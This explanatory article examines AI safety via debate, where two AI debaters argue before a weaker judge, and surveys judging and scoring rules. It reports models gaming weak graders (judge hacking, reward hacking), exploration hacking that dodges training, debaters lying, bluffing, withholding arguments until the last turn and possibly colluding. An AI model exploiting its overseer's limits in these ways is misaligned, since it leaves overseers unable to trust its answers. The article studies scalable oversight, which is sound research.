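# Do AI debaters gain by justifying their claims when the judge cannot check everything?

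## The debate game and the question about justification

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system. The judge picks a winner and training rewards it, so over many debates each system gets better at persuading the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that telling the truth would be the surest way to persuade the judge, since each debater faces an opponent that gains by exposing its errors.

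The proposal addresses a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers largely use to shape a chatbot's behaviour. People rate the system's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones, but they may not be able to when the system is more capable than they are. Asking the system to explain itself may not help either, because, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), people may be equally unable to tell whether the explanation is valid. Christiano, who helped to introduce training on human feedback, said in October 2026 that it "will probably break down at some point" (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, 2026). He expects people to depend increasingly on AI systems to review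 other AI systems.

The breakdown is easy to produce on a small scale. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems and had a smaller, weaker model grade its solutions. They kept the correct answers out of training and used them only to measure accuracy. As training continued, the grades went up and the share of correct solutions went down, because the stronger model had learned to produce wrong solutions that the weaker one would accept. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. In lectures that Wiblin (2026) introduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano made the broader complaint that current training produces models that pursue high scores and cheat to get them, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach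 a model to cheat more cleverly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) frames debate as a way to give the judge an opponent's case against an answer as well as the answer itself. The 2018 paper explains this with the board game Go. A novice cannot assess a move proposed by AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than the novice does. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the best countermove, the first copy can answer that, and so on to the end of the game, when the novice only has to count the score.

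### The rules

In its simplest form the game has five rules.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

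Zero-sum means that whatever one debater gains the other loses. In Kenton and colleagues' version, one debater proposes a solution, the other criticises it, and the judge votes eight times. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25; in general, one receives *r* and the other 1 − *r*. These rewards sum to one instead of zero, which makes no difference to how either side should play. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters whenever both act honestly, but noted that nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, and that two systems with a shared interest could settle on a pair of lies that are consistent with each other.

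The judge's instructions are in ordinary language, and the paper's sample instruction is only that the winner is the agent who "said the most useful true thing". After training, the system can stop after rule 2 and answer without holding a debate. The arguments serve to shape the answers, so a debater has a reason to produce a supporting claim only if the claim helps it win.

The proposal rests on the paper's central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as empirical and say it may hold in some settings and fail in others. In their example, the debaters are asked where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known none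 of this and may have changed sides at each step, but ends up better informed than they would be from the opening answers alone. A complete comparison of Alaska and Bali would cover beaches, prices and the weather in February, but the debate follows a single line of argument, and the judge relies on each debater to have picked the line that most damages the opponent's case.

The authors hope that, if the central claim holds, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium of the game. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Suppose both debaters give the true answer and both know how to refute any false one. A debater who switches to a false answer loses, so neither switches. But an equilibrium can also be dishonest. If the judge tosses a coin whatever the debaters argue, every pair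 of strategies is an equilibrium, including one in which both always lie, so what the debaters do at equilibrium depends on what the judge rewards.

### Adding a list with a judge who can add two numbers

For example, a judge who can add only two numbers might have to decide a debate about the sum of 3, 7, 12, 5, 9, 14, 2 and 40. One debater says 92, which is correct, and the other says 91. The judge cannot tell which answer is right.

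Now suppose that both sides must keep splitting the list. When the opponent challenges a sum, the debater who stated it has to cut that part of the list in half and give a sum for each half. The debater who said 91 needs two numbers that add up to 91, because the judge can check that addition. The first four numbers sum to 27, so the debater says 27 and 64. The opponent knows that the last four sum to 65 and challenges the 64. The debater now needs two numbers that add up to 64. The first pair, 9 and 14, sums to 23, which leaves 41 for the last pair. The opponent challenges the 41. The judge adds 2 and 40, gets 42, and rules against the debater who said 91.

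| Part of the list | True sum | Sum the false answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| All eight numbers | 92 | 91 |
| 9, 14, 2, 40 | 65 | 64 |
| 2, 40 | 42 | 41 |

Moving the error elsewhere does not help the debater defend the false answer. The debater could say 26 and 65 instead, but would then have to split 26 into one sum for 3 and 7 and another for 12 and 5. Those pairs add up to 10 and 17, which total 27, so at least one of the two claims must be wrong. Whenever a total is false, at least one of the two sums given for it must also be false, and the opponent can keep challenging the false sum until the debaters reach a pair the judge can add. The debater who said 92 can answer the same challenges by stating the true sums at every step.

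Adding up all eight numbers would have taken the judge seven additions, but this debate took only three. A debate over about a million numbers would take about twenty. The judge decided the debate without learning whether 27 or 23 was correct.

For the procedure to work, the opponent has to know which half is false. If it had challenged the 27, the other debater could have split that truthfully into 10 and 17, the judge would have found nothing wrong, and 91 would have stood. The procedure also needs enough depth, meaning enough rounds of challenge and answer. If the debate ends after one split, the judge has 27 + 64 from one debater and 27 + 65 from the other, both correctly added, and cannot tell which total is right.

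### What the rules leave out

The example works only because it adds a requirement, absent from the five rules, that challenged debaters break their claims into smaller ones, a step usually called decomposition. Irving and colleagues build the same requirement into their own example, about counting the prime numbers below some enormous bound. Alice gives a count for the whole range and one for the lower half. Bob says which half she has lied about, and Alice "must then justify herself" by giving the count up to the midpoint of that half. They continue until a single number is left, which the judge tests. In this idealised setting, which Irving and colleagues connect to a theorem of complexity theory, the protocol requires Alice to answer. In the vacation debate, she brought up the passport because it would win, although nobody obliged her to.

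Without the extra requirement, a debater will split a claim when splitting improves its chances, and it is not obvious that it does. The debater who says 91 can stop there. If the opponent volunteers that 92 is 27 plus 65, the judge can confirm the addition but not the 65. The debater defending 91 can call the 65 a lie without giving reasons, leaving the judge with one unverified statement against another. The opponent has also made two more claims for the other debater to attack.

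Abram Demski raised this problem in *How should AI debate be judged?*, posted on 15 July 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He used the same kind of judge, one who can add only two numbers, and imagined a debater that declines to support its total because it has no incentive to. In the exchange with Christiano that followed, he separated three questions.

The question is whether debaters have an incentive to justify their assertions. A justification here is any further claim that a debater offers in support of an earlier one. Whether a debater gains by offering one depends on how the judge treats unsupported claims. Both debaters have a reason to split the list if the judge counts an unsupported claim of 91 as a forfeit, but not if the judge decides on a hunch.

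*If they do justify, do they have an incentive to do it honestly?* A debater might defend the true total with false parts, claiming that 92 is 30 plus 62. The total and the addition are right, but both supporting claims are wrong. Or it might argue in a circle: 91 is 27 plus 64, and the second half must be 64 because 91 minus 27 is 64. The judge can check each step, but the second step never uses the numbers in the list. Demski worried in particular about circular arguments too long for the debate to expose, and about chains of reasons with a flaw too many steps down for the debate to reach.

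*When the judge cannot fully verify a justification, does it make sense to trust any of it, given that one of the debaters is probably lying?* The judge whose debate ended after one split faces this question. Told that 91 is 27 plus 64, the judge can check the addition but not the 27 or the 64. The debaters agree about the 27, but their agreement is evidence only if the opponent could have spotted a false 27 and would have gained by saying so. Trust in what the judge cannot check has to come from the debaters' incentives and abilities, which the other two questions put in doubt. Christiano, replying to Demski, described what a judge may infer from claims that could survive a given number of further challenges as "basically the open research question".

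### Equilibrium and training

Each of Demski's questions can be asked about equilibrium or about training, and the answers can differ. An equilibrium is a point where learning could settle, but its existence doesn't guarantee that training will reach it or stay there.

Early in training, neither debater adds reliably. One says that 91 is 27 plus 64, and the other objects to the 27. The judge has no reason to believe either debater, so splitting the list is not rewarded and training does not reinforce it. Demski worried that debaters may never learn to split, because splitting is rewarded only once opponents are good at catching false splits. Late in training, if both debaters nearly always say 92, challenges become rare and the debaters have little left to practise on. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which two agents learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they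 no longer meet any, and then lose to one that has gone back to lying. They knew of no theory guaranteeing that self-play, in which a system trains against itself, converges to the best strategy.

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketch how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. Their sketch separates the claim that training has come close to an equilibrium from the claim that, near an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. The first claim can be false even when the second is true. For instance, a model might avoid ever trying certain winning counterarguments, so that training never has the chance to reward them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and had no reliable way to rule it out. A proof that honest justification is the best strategy therefore does not establish what trained debaters will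 do. If debaters make mostly bare assertions during a training run, it may only be because they have not yet found a better strategy.

The evidence on Demski's questions includes arguments about how a judge should rule and how to score the debaters, economists' models of persuasion, and debates that OpenAI staged between people. It also includes mathematical proofs about particular protocols, experiments with human and AI judges, and, by late 2026, training runs in which AI debaters learned to win.

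## What different judging rules reward

The sample instruction in the 2018 paper, to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing, does not cover how judges should treat a claim they cannot check. Demski wanted a fuller instruction that would make honest debate an equilibrium and reward debaters for improving while they are still far from it. He also wanted a person to be able to follow it both early in training, when the debaters argue badly, and late in training, when they argue well. He tried several rules with the list-adding problem in mind and concluded that none gave a debater a good reason to split the sum.

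### Ruling for the answer that seems more likely

Under the simplest rule, honest judging, the judge hears the debate and then picks the answer they think is more likely to be true. Demski would have liked this rule to work, since the judge only has to give an opinion. Whether it rewards splitting depends on how much the judge trusts the debaters.

A judge who believes only what they can check can catch a false claim and still not know which total is right. Once 91 has been split down to the last pair, the judge sees that the debater gave 41 as the sum of two numbers that add up to 42. The other six numbers would add up to 50 if the total is 92, or 49 if it is 91, and the judge has checked neither sum. The debaters agreed on 27 for the first four numbers and 23 for the next two, which with 42 make 92, but this judge doesn't accept a sum just because the debaters agree on it. As Demski put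 it, when both sides perform poorly, catching one in a lie is little evidence that the other is right.

Such a judge does reward splitting if the debate has room for all seven additions, because the judge can then confirm every step up to 92. But the judge then does all the adding, and a list of a million numbers would take nearly a million steps.

A different problem arises when the judge knows that the first debater to answer has nearly always been right. The judge will accept the first answer with or without a split, so splitting adds nothing. Even a proven falsehood may not change the ruling, because a debater can get a detail wrong and still have the right total. As an invented example, suppose the judge starts out 95% confident in the first answer, and such mistakes are four times as common when the answer is wrong as when it is right. After catching a mistake, the judge is still about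 83% confident in the first answer and rules for the debater who made the mistake.

Demski compared honest judging with school debating, where a judge who voted on their honest opinion of the motion would usually fail to reward good arguments. An argument that doesn't change the judge's opinion gets no reward, so a correct split early in training goes unrewarded if the debater cannot yet defend its parts. He conceded that a moderately trusting judge might do better, but wanted to see the argument for it.

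Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended honest judging and proposed changing the training instead. Developers could first train the debaters on transcripts of human debates, or train the system to predict human behaviour in general so that it could also predict the judge's ruling. Either would help while the debaters are still poor. Demski answered that a problem would remain late in training, because the reward for staying honest weakens once the judge expects honesty. If the feedback is poor both when debaters lie a lot and when they hardly ever lie, it would have to be good somewhere in between, and he saw no reason to expect that on questions that need long debates.

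### Letting unanswered claims stand

Judges of school debates often use a convention that punishes a debater for failing to respond. A statement counts as right if nobody opposes it and as wrong if somebody refutes it, unless somebody refutes the refutation. Demski dismissed the convention without examining it in detail, because it rewards whoever gets the last word. Suppose the debater defending 92 splits it into 27 for the first four numbers and 65 for the rest, and the opponent uses the final turn to say that the first four add up to 28. Nobody can answer, so the judge counts the 27 as wrong, and the 92 with it. If the debater had only stated 92, the opponent could have denied that in the final turn instead. The debater with the last turn wins in both cases, so splitting makes no difference.

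*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a post by a former competitor in American policy debate, describes critic models that exploit the last turn by holding back their most valuable criticism until then. The post recommends a remedy from policy debate, where two teams give four long speeches, called constructives, and then four shorter rebuttals. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in the rebuttals. The speaking order also flips before the rebuttals, so the team proposing a plan speaks both first and last.

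Ethan Elasky, who works on debate for AI safety, suggested a similar restriction in reply. Debaters could introduce an argument only in their first speech or in direct response to something new. In the list example, the opponent would have to dispute the 27 when it first appears, while the other debater still has time to split it into 10 and 17. Elasky also suggested letting either debater give up some reward for another round, and having both speak at the same time. A ban on late arguments stops a debater from winning with a denial that comes too late to answer. It also makes the opponent's early silence more informative, although the judge still has to decide how much weight to give it.

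### Punishing the first falsehood

Irving and colleagues wrote that a debater who switches arguments midway admits defeat. In their vacation example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob replies with Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska.

Demski took this passage to suggest a stricter rule: the first debater to say something the judge thinks is false, perhaps after hearing the opponent's arguments, loses. If neither debater does so, the judge falls back on honest judging. At first he thought the rule would train debaters to stay honest for longer and longer. He changed his mind because the opponent can help the judge only with arguments that the judge can accept on their merits. The judge does not assume that an unrefuted claim is true, so a debater can safely give a false sum of four numbers as long as the debate never gets down to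 a pair.

He imagined a debate to illustrate the problem. The first debater says that the sum of the list is 92. The second asks for evidence, and the first replies, "I have no incentive to." The second then offers 91 and splits it into 50 for the first half of the list and 41 for the second half. The first calls this a lie but declines to say where the error is. It says that judges trust whoever answers first, so "as long as I don't open myself to refutation, I win by default." The second protests that each debater is supposed to back its claims with further claims that the other can attack, until the liar gets caught. The first replies that the rules do not require this, and that the debate is too short to add up the whole list, so the evidence alone could never persuade the judge and the ruling will depend on trust. The second then insults the first, which cites the insult as a sign of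 bad character and wins.

The first debater could have said all this to defend a wrong total. Refusing to justify the total works because each supporting claim might be wrong and the judge gives no credit for it. To defend 92 down to a pair of numbers, a debater has to state five sums: 92, 27, 65, 23 and 42. If each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 23%. A debater who states only the total has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the judge will not detect the error if there is one.

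### Trusting claims according to the depth that remains

Christiano replied the next day with a rule that ties the judge's trust to the number of rounds left.

- With no rounds left, judges use their own best guess after reading what the debaters said.
- With N + 1 rounds left and no challenge from either side, the judge assumes that the debaters could have defended each of their claims in a debate of depth N, and answers on that assumption.
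- If the debaters disagree about a supporting claim, that disagreement becomes the whole debate, with one round fewer. Whoever wins it wins everything, and the judge ignores the original question.

The last part comes from rules that OpenAI was using in experiments with people at the end of 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues published them in *Writeup* (February 2020).

In the list example, the rule lets the judge trust longer sums when more rounds remain. With no rounds left, the judge can check the sum of two numbers by adding them. With one round left, a debater can split four numbers into two pairs and state the sum of each. A capable opponent who saw a false sum could challenge it and win, so if that opponent lets both sums pass, the judge can accept them and add them together. The same reasoning covers eight numbers with two rounds left, and the length doubles with each further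 round.

| Rounds left | Longest list whose sum the debate can settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 numbers |
| 1 | 4 numbers |
| 2 | 8 numbers |
| 19 | 1,048,576 numbers |

Suppose that two rounds are left, one debater says 91 and stops, and the other says that 92 is 27 plus 65. Neither challenges anything. The judge asks which claims could survive one more round. A one-round debate cannot settle the sum of eight numbers, so both 91 and 92 could survive it, and the judge learns nothing from the lack of a challenge. But one round is enough to expose a false sum of four numbers, so the judge can accept 27 and 65, add them, and rule for 92. This matches Christiano's prediction that if one player justifies and the other neither justifies nor challenges, "the one who justifies will win."

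The judge's trust also depends on the kind of justification. In Christiano's account, a good debater with T + 1 rounds left chooses supporting claims that can be settled in T rounds, and the judge more or less ignores claims that both sides could defend for T rounds. In practice, OpenAI's judges had simpler instructions. They assumed both debaters' answers were reasonable, and the debater whose arguments were simple enough to support conclusively in the time available usually won.

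Under this rule, a debater can lose by supporting a correct answer with a false claim. For example, a debater who defends the true total of 92 as 30 plus 62 can lose the whole debate if the 30 is wrong. Christiano accepted that such a justification might succeed early in training, but he expected opponents to learn to challenge it until only honest justifications were defensible. Because one disputed claim decides the whole debate, however, the judge in this case rules against the debater with the correct answer. Christiano mentioned newer rules under which the debaters return to the original question after settling the smaller one, and a debater who made an indefensible claim is penalized.

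Demski first suspected that this was the same as the school convention, under which unanswered claims stand. The two rules are similar when many rounds remain, but they treat the last turn differently. A denial on the final turn wins under the school convention, while Christiano's rule gives it only as much credit as the judge would give it unaided, because nobody had a chance to challenge it. Demski also asked whether the rule amounts to honest judging in the end. Christiano answered that the rule and honest judging will eventually agree if debate works and the judge believes it does, but that the case for debate does not depend on this.

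### Loops, delay and the length of the debate

The argument about the list works because each split produces shorter lists, ending at pairs that the judge can add. Demski objected that debaters need not argue this way. They could make long circular arguments, bury flaws deep in an argument, or offer a chain of reasons that never ends.

Commenters on Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), a post about a related proposal, had discussed this problem using the same list-adding example. In Hubinger's scheme, one model predicts what a person will eventually conclude, and another looks for arguments that would prove the prediction wrong. One commenter imagined a model justifying "8 − 5 = 2" with "2 + 5 = 8", and then justifying "2 + 5 = 8" with "8 − 5 = 2". If the equations were much longer, a person might be able to check that each follows from the other without seeing that both are false.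 The commenter was less worried about debate, because a debate follows one line of argument to its end and the opponent can point out a loop short enough to fit inside it.

For circular arguments too long to point out, Christiano relied on how the judge decides when no rounds are left. A judge who then hears "X because Y and Z" should accept X only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident. A debater who gets the 64 by subtracting 27 from 91 has assumed the disputed total, so the judge stays uncertain about the 64 and everything that rests on it. A circular argument therefore leaves its conclusion about as doubtful as before.

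Another commenter under Hubinger's post proposed a rule that stops circular arguments from winning but may not let true answers win either. Under this rule, a debater must give up some of its score to continue the debate on a claim of its choice. A debater with a sound argument can do this, reach something the judge can check, and win. If its argument is circular or endless, it never reaches such a point, however many points it gives up, so it loses. If neither debater gives up points, the judge sees two conflicting answers and trusts neither. By the commenter's account, an answer with endless support loses to one with finite support but draws with one that has no support. A true answer would presumably also draw if its support were finite but too long for the debate, and its defender would gain nothing by beginning to explain.

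Demski also lists delay as a tactic. If the rules require splits but not halves, the debater who says 91 can peel off one number at a time, first splitting 91 into 3 plus 88, then 88 into 7 plus 81. Reducing the false claim to a pair of numbers would then take six splits, compared with two under halving. But with two rounds left, Christiano's rule lets the judge ignore the 88, because a false sum of seven numbers could go unexposed for one more round. The opponent's 27 and 65 are sums short enough to count. The opponent must still avoid using its rounds to dispute the 88, so the result depends partly on which disagreement the debate pursues. Barnes and colleagues had no settled way to choose, and to be conservative they let the dishonest debater pick.

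Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard to answer in the available time and successfully argues that this ignorance is justified. In their example, a debate about a board game is limited to 100 statements, but the losing side can hold out for longer than that. Alice says that 100 moves will not settle the game, and the two play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice stalling. If Bob has not won after 100 moves, Alice has made her point. Irving and colleagues also recognized that debate would be useless if pleading ignorance always worked, and that debaters would have to give confident answers to questions they could not settle if it rarely did.

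Christiano confirmed that the debaters know how long the debate will be. Demski objected that a debater can then make an indefensible claim on the last turn, and a claim that takes more than one turn to refute on the turn before it. He proposed ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every round, so that debaters would expect to have to defend every statement equally, whenever they made it. But a long sum takes more rounds to check than a short one. If there is a 10% chance of stopping before each round, a false sum of eight numbers has an 81% chance of being traced down to a pair of numbers, while a false sum of a million numbers has about a 14% chance. If the length is known, the judge can instead discount only the claims that there are too few rounds left to test.

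### The order of the answers

The debater in Demski's dialogue relied on the judge's trust in whoever answers first. That trust can be reasonable, because if the first debater is competent and the second has to give a different answer, the second answer will nearly always be worse. The judge can then favour the first answer without weighing the arguments, so neither debater gains by splitting the sum. Having both answer at once removes this bias, but the debaters are often copies of the same neural network, so both may say 92 and have nothing to argue about.

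Irving and colleagues had considered a related problem, the advantage of speaking first or last. They suggested having the debaters make their statements simultaneously, holding two debates with the order reversed, or compensating the disadvantaged debater, as Go does by giving the second player 6.5 points. Reversing the order makes the contest fair, but if the judge favours the first answer in both debates, each debater wins once and the result is a tie.

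The assumption that the second debater has to lie surprised Kosoy. She had pictured yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the sum 92?", with one debater assigned to each side. Demski agreed that this setup greatly reduced his worries about honest judging. One debater now has to defend a falsehood, so there can be no equilibrium in which both tell the truth, and success would instead mean that debates usually expose the false side. Demski still had a practical reservation, because the best answer to many questions is "it depends" or that the question rests on a mistake.

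Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, proposed drawing new answers or moving on to another question whenever both debaters give the same answer. Demski replied that the debaters might agree long before their answers are any good, because they share a network, and that skipping those questions would leave the errors uncorrected. Shah then suggested a bonus for giving varied answers, which developers could phase out during training. Demski accepted that some version of this would probably work.

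Another possibility was to hide from the judge which debater answered first, but Demski saw that the debaters might reveal the order. A debater could argue that 91 is what an opponent would choose after seeing 92 and looking for something close to it. If the debaters could inspect each other's internal computations, one might even prove that the other had seen its answer. Demski also relayed a suggestion from the researcher Scott Garrabrant to have the two sides defend answers to unrelated questions and let the judge decide which side argued better, so that identical answers would no longer be a problem.

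Kosoy preferred to change the reward. The judge states a probability that each answer is correct, p1 and p2. The first debater receives p1 − p2 and the second receives p2 − p1. If the judge gives the answer 92 a probability of 70% and the answer 91 a probability of 20%, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. A split that makes the judge a little more confident earns a little more, even if it would not have changed the winner. Irving and colleagues had considered graded scores because a debater who is behind has reason to gamble when only winning counts, perhaps by misleading the judge. A graded score penalises gambles that make the debater's average result worse.

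If both debaters say 92, each receives zero under Kosoy's formula, and Demski objected that they then learn nothing. Kosoy replied that zero is the middle of a range from −1 to 1, so a learning system would still have a reason to look for something better. She granted that two debaters with the same answer have no incentive to find flaws in it. She also noted that judges who keep hearing good answers might get used to giving high scores and stop examining the arguments, and that Garrabrant's unrelated questions would not prevent this.

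Her remedy used four AI systems with hidden roles. Two of them, A1 and A2, each give an answer and take no further part. A coin toss that only they can see makes one the proponent and the other the opponent. The proponent's reward is the judge's final probability for its answer, and the opponent's reward is the negative of that probability. Two more systems, B1 and B2, debate the answers for rewards of p1 − p2 and p2 − p1. They do not know the result of the coin toss and cannot inspect A1 or A2, so they cannot prove to the judge which answer came from the proponent, and the judge has to rely on their arguments.

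By the end of the exchange, Demski thought that the problem of answer order had a solution, though a fiddly one. The published rules had answered some of his other questions. He remained sceptical that debate can establish a conclusion whose full justification is too large to show to the judge. That possibility depends on factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a large problem by solving many small pieces separately. Kosoy thought debate would be useful even without it, if all AI systems could do was find answers much faster than people and then explain them in full. Demski felt much better about this version, under which a judge could insist on seeing all seven additions. Christiano replied that he mostly cared about the more ambitious version. He conceded that his assumption about unchallenged claims would be wrong at the start of training, and that even at the end of training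 it would support only the weaker conclusion that neither debater expects to gain much by continuing.

### How much an unchallenged claim should count

Irving and colleagues had already treated silence as an admission, in a game where it works well. Two people argue before a judge about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can see the photograph but the judge cannot, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can see that she is lying, prove it by revealing the pixel, and win the game. If he doesn't reveal it, he is therefore admitting that she told the truth.

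In debates about harder questions, a debater may also keep quiet to protect a lead. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that any claim without an objection had no obvious flaw, and that any objection a debater conceded was more likely than not valid. But they were "pretty sure this is not a correct description" of how a judge should reason. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, even a false one. The debater who is ahead will contest the false objection only if that gives it a better chance of winning than conceding, so it may let the objection stand. Demski later proposed a scoring scheme that changes what debaters gain by conceding.

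Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much a judge can infer from a claim left standing. Two quantities matter. The catch rate is the chance that the opponent exposes the claim to the judge if it is false. The false-alarm rate is the chance that the opponent persuades the judge to reject the claim if it is true. A true claim is left standing with probability 1 − false-alarm rate, and a false claim with probability 1 − catch rate. When the judge sees that a claim has been left standing, the odds that it is true change as follows:

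new odds = old odds × (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − catch rate)

Suppose the judge starts with even odds on the claim that the first four numbers add up to 27, and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

| Catch rate | Odds multiplied by | Belief that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.5 | about 90% |
| 25% | about 1.27 | about 56% |
| 5% | 1 | 50% |

With a catch rate of 90%, a debater gains a good deal by offering a claim that survives. The gain shrinks when the conclusion needs several such claims. If 92 rests on both 27 and 65, and the judge treats them as independent, the judge's belief that both are true is about 82%. With a catch rate of 25%, that belief is only about 31%, up from 25% before the debate. With no rounds left, both rates are zero because nobody can challenge anything, so the formula leaves the judge's belief unchanged, in agreement with Christiano's rule. The judge's belief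 in the 27 should also stay the same in the bottom row of the table, because the opponent has plenty of time to object but defeats true claims as often as false ones.

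## Scoring that rewards conceding, and its limits

A debater that is about to lose has little reason to stop arguing, since even a weak or false objection might save it. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (29 December 2020), Demski proposed a scoring scheme that would make such a debater concede. He still doubted factored cognition and wanted a case for debate that would hold without it.

### Defeaters

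The starting point was a hypothesis by Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, that whenever an outcome would violate a person's values, someone could explain to that person why. Demski called such an explanation a defeater, meaning a reply that shows the judge why a proposal or argument is bad. If every bad proposal has a defeater, a judge with a trustworthy source of defeaters can avoid bad proposals.

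An AI system trained only to attack proposals would not be trustworthy, because it would learn to talk the judge out of good ones too. Demski therefore assumed that bad defeaters also have defeaters, and that the same holds at every later step. He reasoned that it is hard to say what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could explain.

In his version of the game, one debater makes a proposal, then the two take turns. After each turn, the judge considers only the new statement and asks whether it would defeat the previous one if left unanswered.

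| What the speaker does | Speaker's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a reply that seems decisive | +1 | −2 |
| Gives an unconvincing reply | 0 | 0 |
| Concedes | 0 | 0 |

The points add up over the debate, which ends when neither side has more to say, or with some probability after each turn. In Demski's example, a person has found a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first debater suggests buying a kitten. The second replies that the person may soon move to a flat that does not allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work instead. The judge finds this convincing, so the second debater gains one point and the first loses two. The first then says that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's health-conscious colleagues would hardly touch the donuts. The judge finds this convincing too, and the second debater concedes. Both finish on −1, whereas they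 would have finished on 0 if the second debater had conceded at the start.

The scheme gives debaters some reason to justify their claims. Demski said in the comments that if one debater merely states an answer, the other may object that it "offers no argument for its position" and score for that. The debater who says only 92 can therefore lose two points. But splitting 92 into 27 and 65 may not help, because the judge takes each statement on its merits and does not assume that the debater could defend either number.

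Demski therefore limited his argument to problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check once explained. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the task is to find a short route through many cities. A debater can name a route, and the judge can add up the distances. The list of eight numbers also qualifies, but a list of a million does not. Debaters can use later turns to correct the judge's mistakes. In an example that Demski called a little absurd, the judge approves any route described as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking its length, and the opponent's reply gets the judge to look at the distances.

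### When a reply is worth making

Conceding earns nothing, so a debater should reply only if it expects to gain by doing so. If *s* is the chance that its reply succeeds and *r* is the chance that the opponent then refutes that reply, then, leaving aside any later turns,

expected points from replying = *s* − 2*r*

The debater should speak only if *s* is more than twice *r*. In an invented example, honest replies to false statements succeed 80% of the time. The table shows what a debater can expect when dishonest replies to true statements succeed 30% or 50% of the time.

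| Chance that a dishonest reply succeeds | Honest reply to a lie | Dishonest reply to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| 50% | −0.2 | −1.1 |

At 30%, debaters refute lies and leave true statements alone. At 50%, they still have no reason to attack true statements, but they also do better by conceding to lies, even though an honest reply is much more likely to succeed than a dishonest one. Demski said that lying has to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. He added that lies differ in difficulty, so a general argument would need the easiest lie to be twice as hard as the hardest true refutation.

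These figures assume that the opponent always tries to answer. If lying is hard enough that debaters seldom attempt it, refuting a lie carries little risk, and honesty reinforces itself. Dishonesty can also reinforce itself, because lying carries little risk when debaters seldom try to refute lies.

The two-point penalty is meant to discourage bluffing. Suppose a debater has run out of honest replies but can think of a false one that will convince the judge for the moment. The opponent will refute it unless the debate stops first, which happens with probability *p*. With a one-point penalty, the bluff would earn 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* on average, which is always positive. With a two-point penalty, it earns 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. If the debate has a 10% chance of stopping first, the bluff gains an average of 0.1 points with the one-point penalty but loses 0.8 with the two-point penalty.

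A two-point penalty is larger than this calculation requires. If the opponent was certain to refute a bluff, any penalty above 1/(1 − *p*), or about 1.11 points here, would make bluffing unprofitable. A penalty of 1.2 would also make it worthwhile to answer the lie in the bottom row of the table, with an expected gain of 0.2. But a smaller penalty deters fewer of the bluffs that opponents sometimes fail to refute. The developer has to balance discouraging false replies against encouraging true ones, and the best penalty depends on success rates that nobody knows in advance.

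### Kovařík's case for zero-sum rewards

A penalty of one point would have kept the game zero-sum. With a penalty of two, each successful reply lowers the debaters' combined score by one point, so they share an interest in not replying to each other.

Vojtěch Kovařík had warned against shared interests of this kind in a post of 3 July 2020. Like Demski, he saw debate mainly as a way of finding hidden flaws in an AI system's answers, but he concluded that the rewards had to be fully opposed. He imagined a debater that notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but it is better off keeping quiet if confusion counts as a loss for both sides. Kovařík expected any departure from opposed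 rewards to create a similar conflict between exposing flaws and protecting the debaters' combined reward. He suggested testing each proposed change by imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people.

Demski agreed that penalising both sides for an unclear debate would discourage honest objections, and accepted that the broader worry applied to his own scheme unless the debaters were already honest. If a persuasive false reply is always available, his game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain a little by making the other lose more. A debater that does not trust its opponent may resign early to avoid further losses.

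Demski was less worried that debaters would deliberately spare each other. Because the judge scores each statement straight away, developers could train a debater to care only about the reaction to that statement and the next one. It would then have no reason to hold back now in return for a favour later. He granted that a system might still develop longer-term aims during training and collude to achieve them, but considered that a general AI safety problem that needed its own solution.

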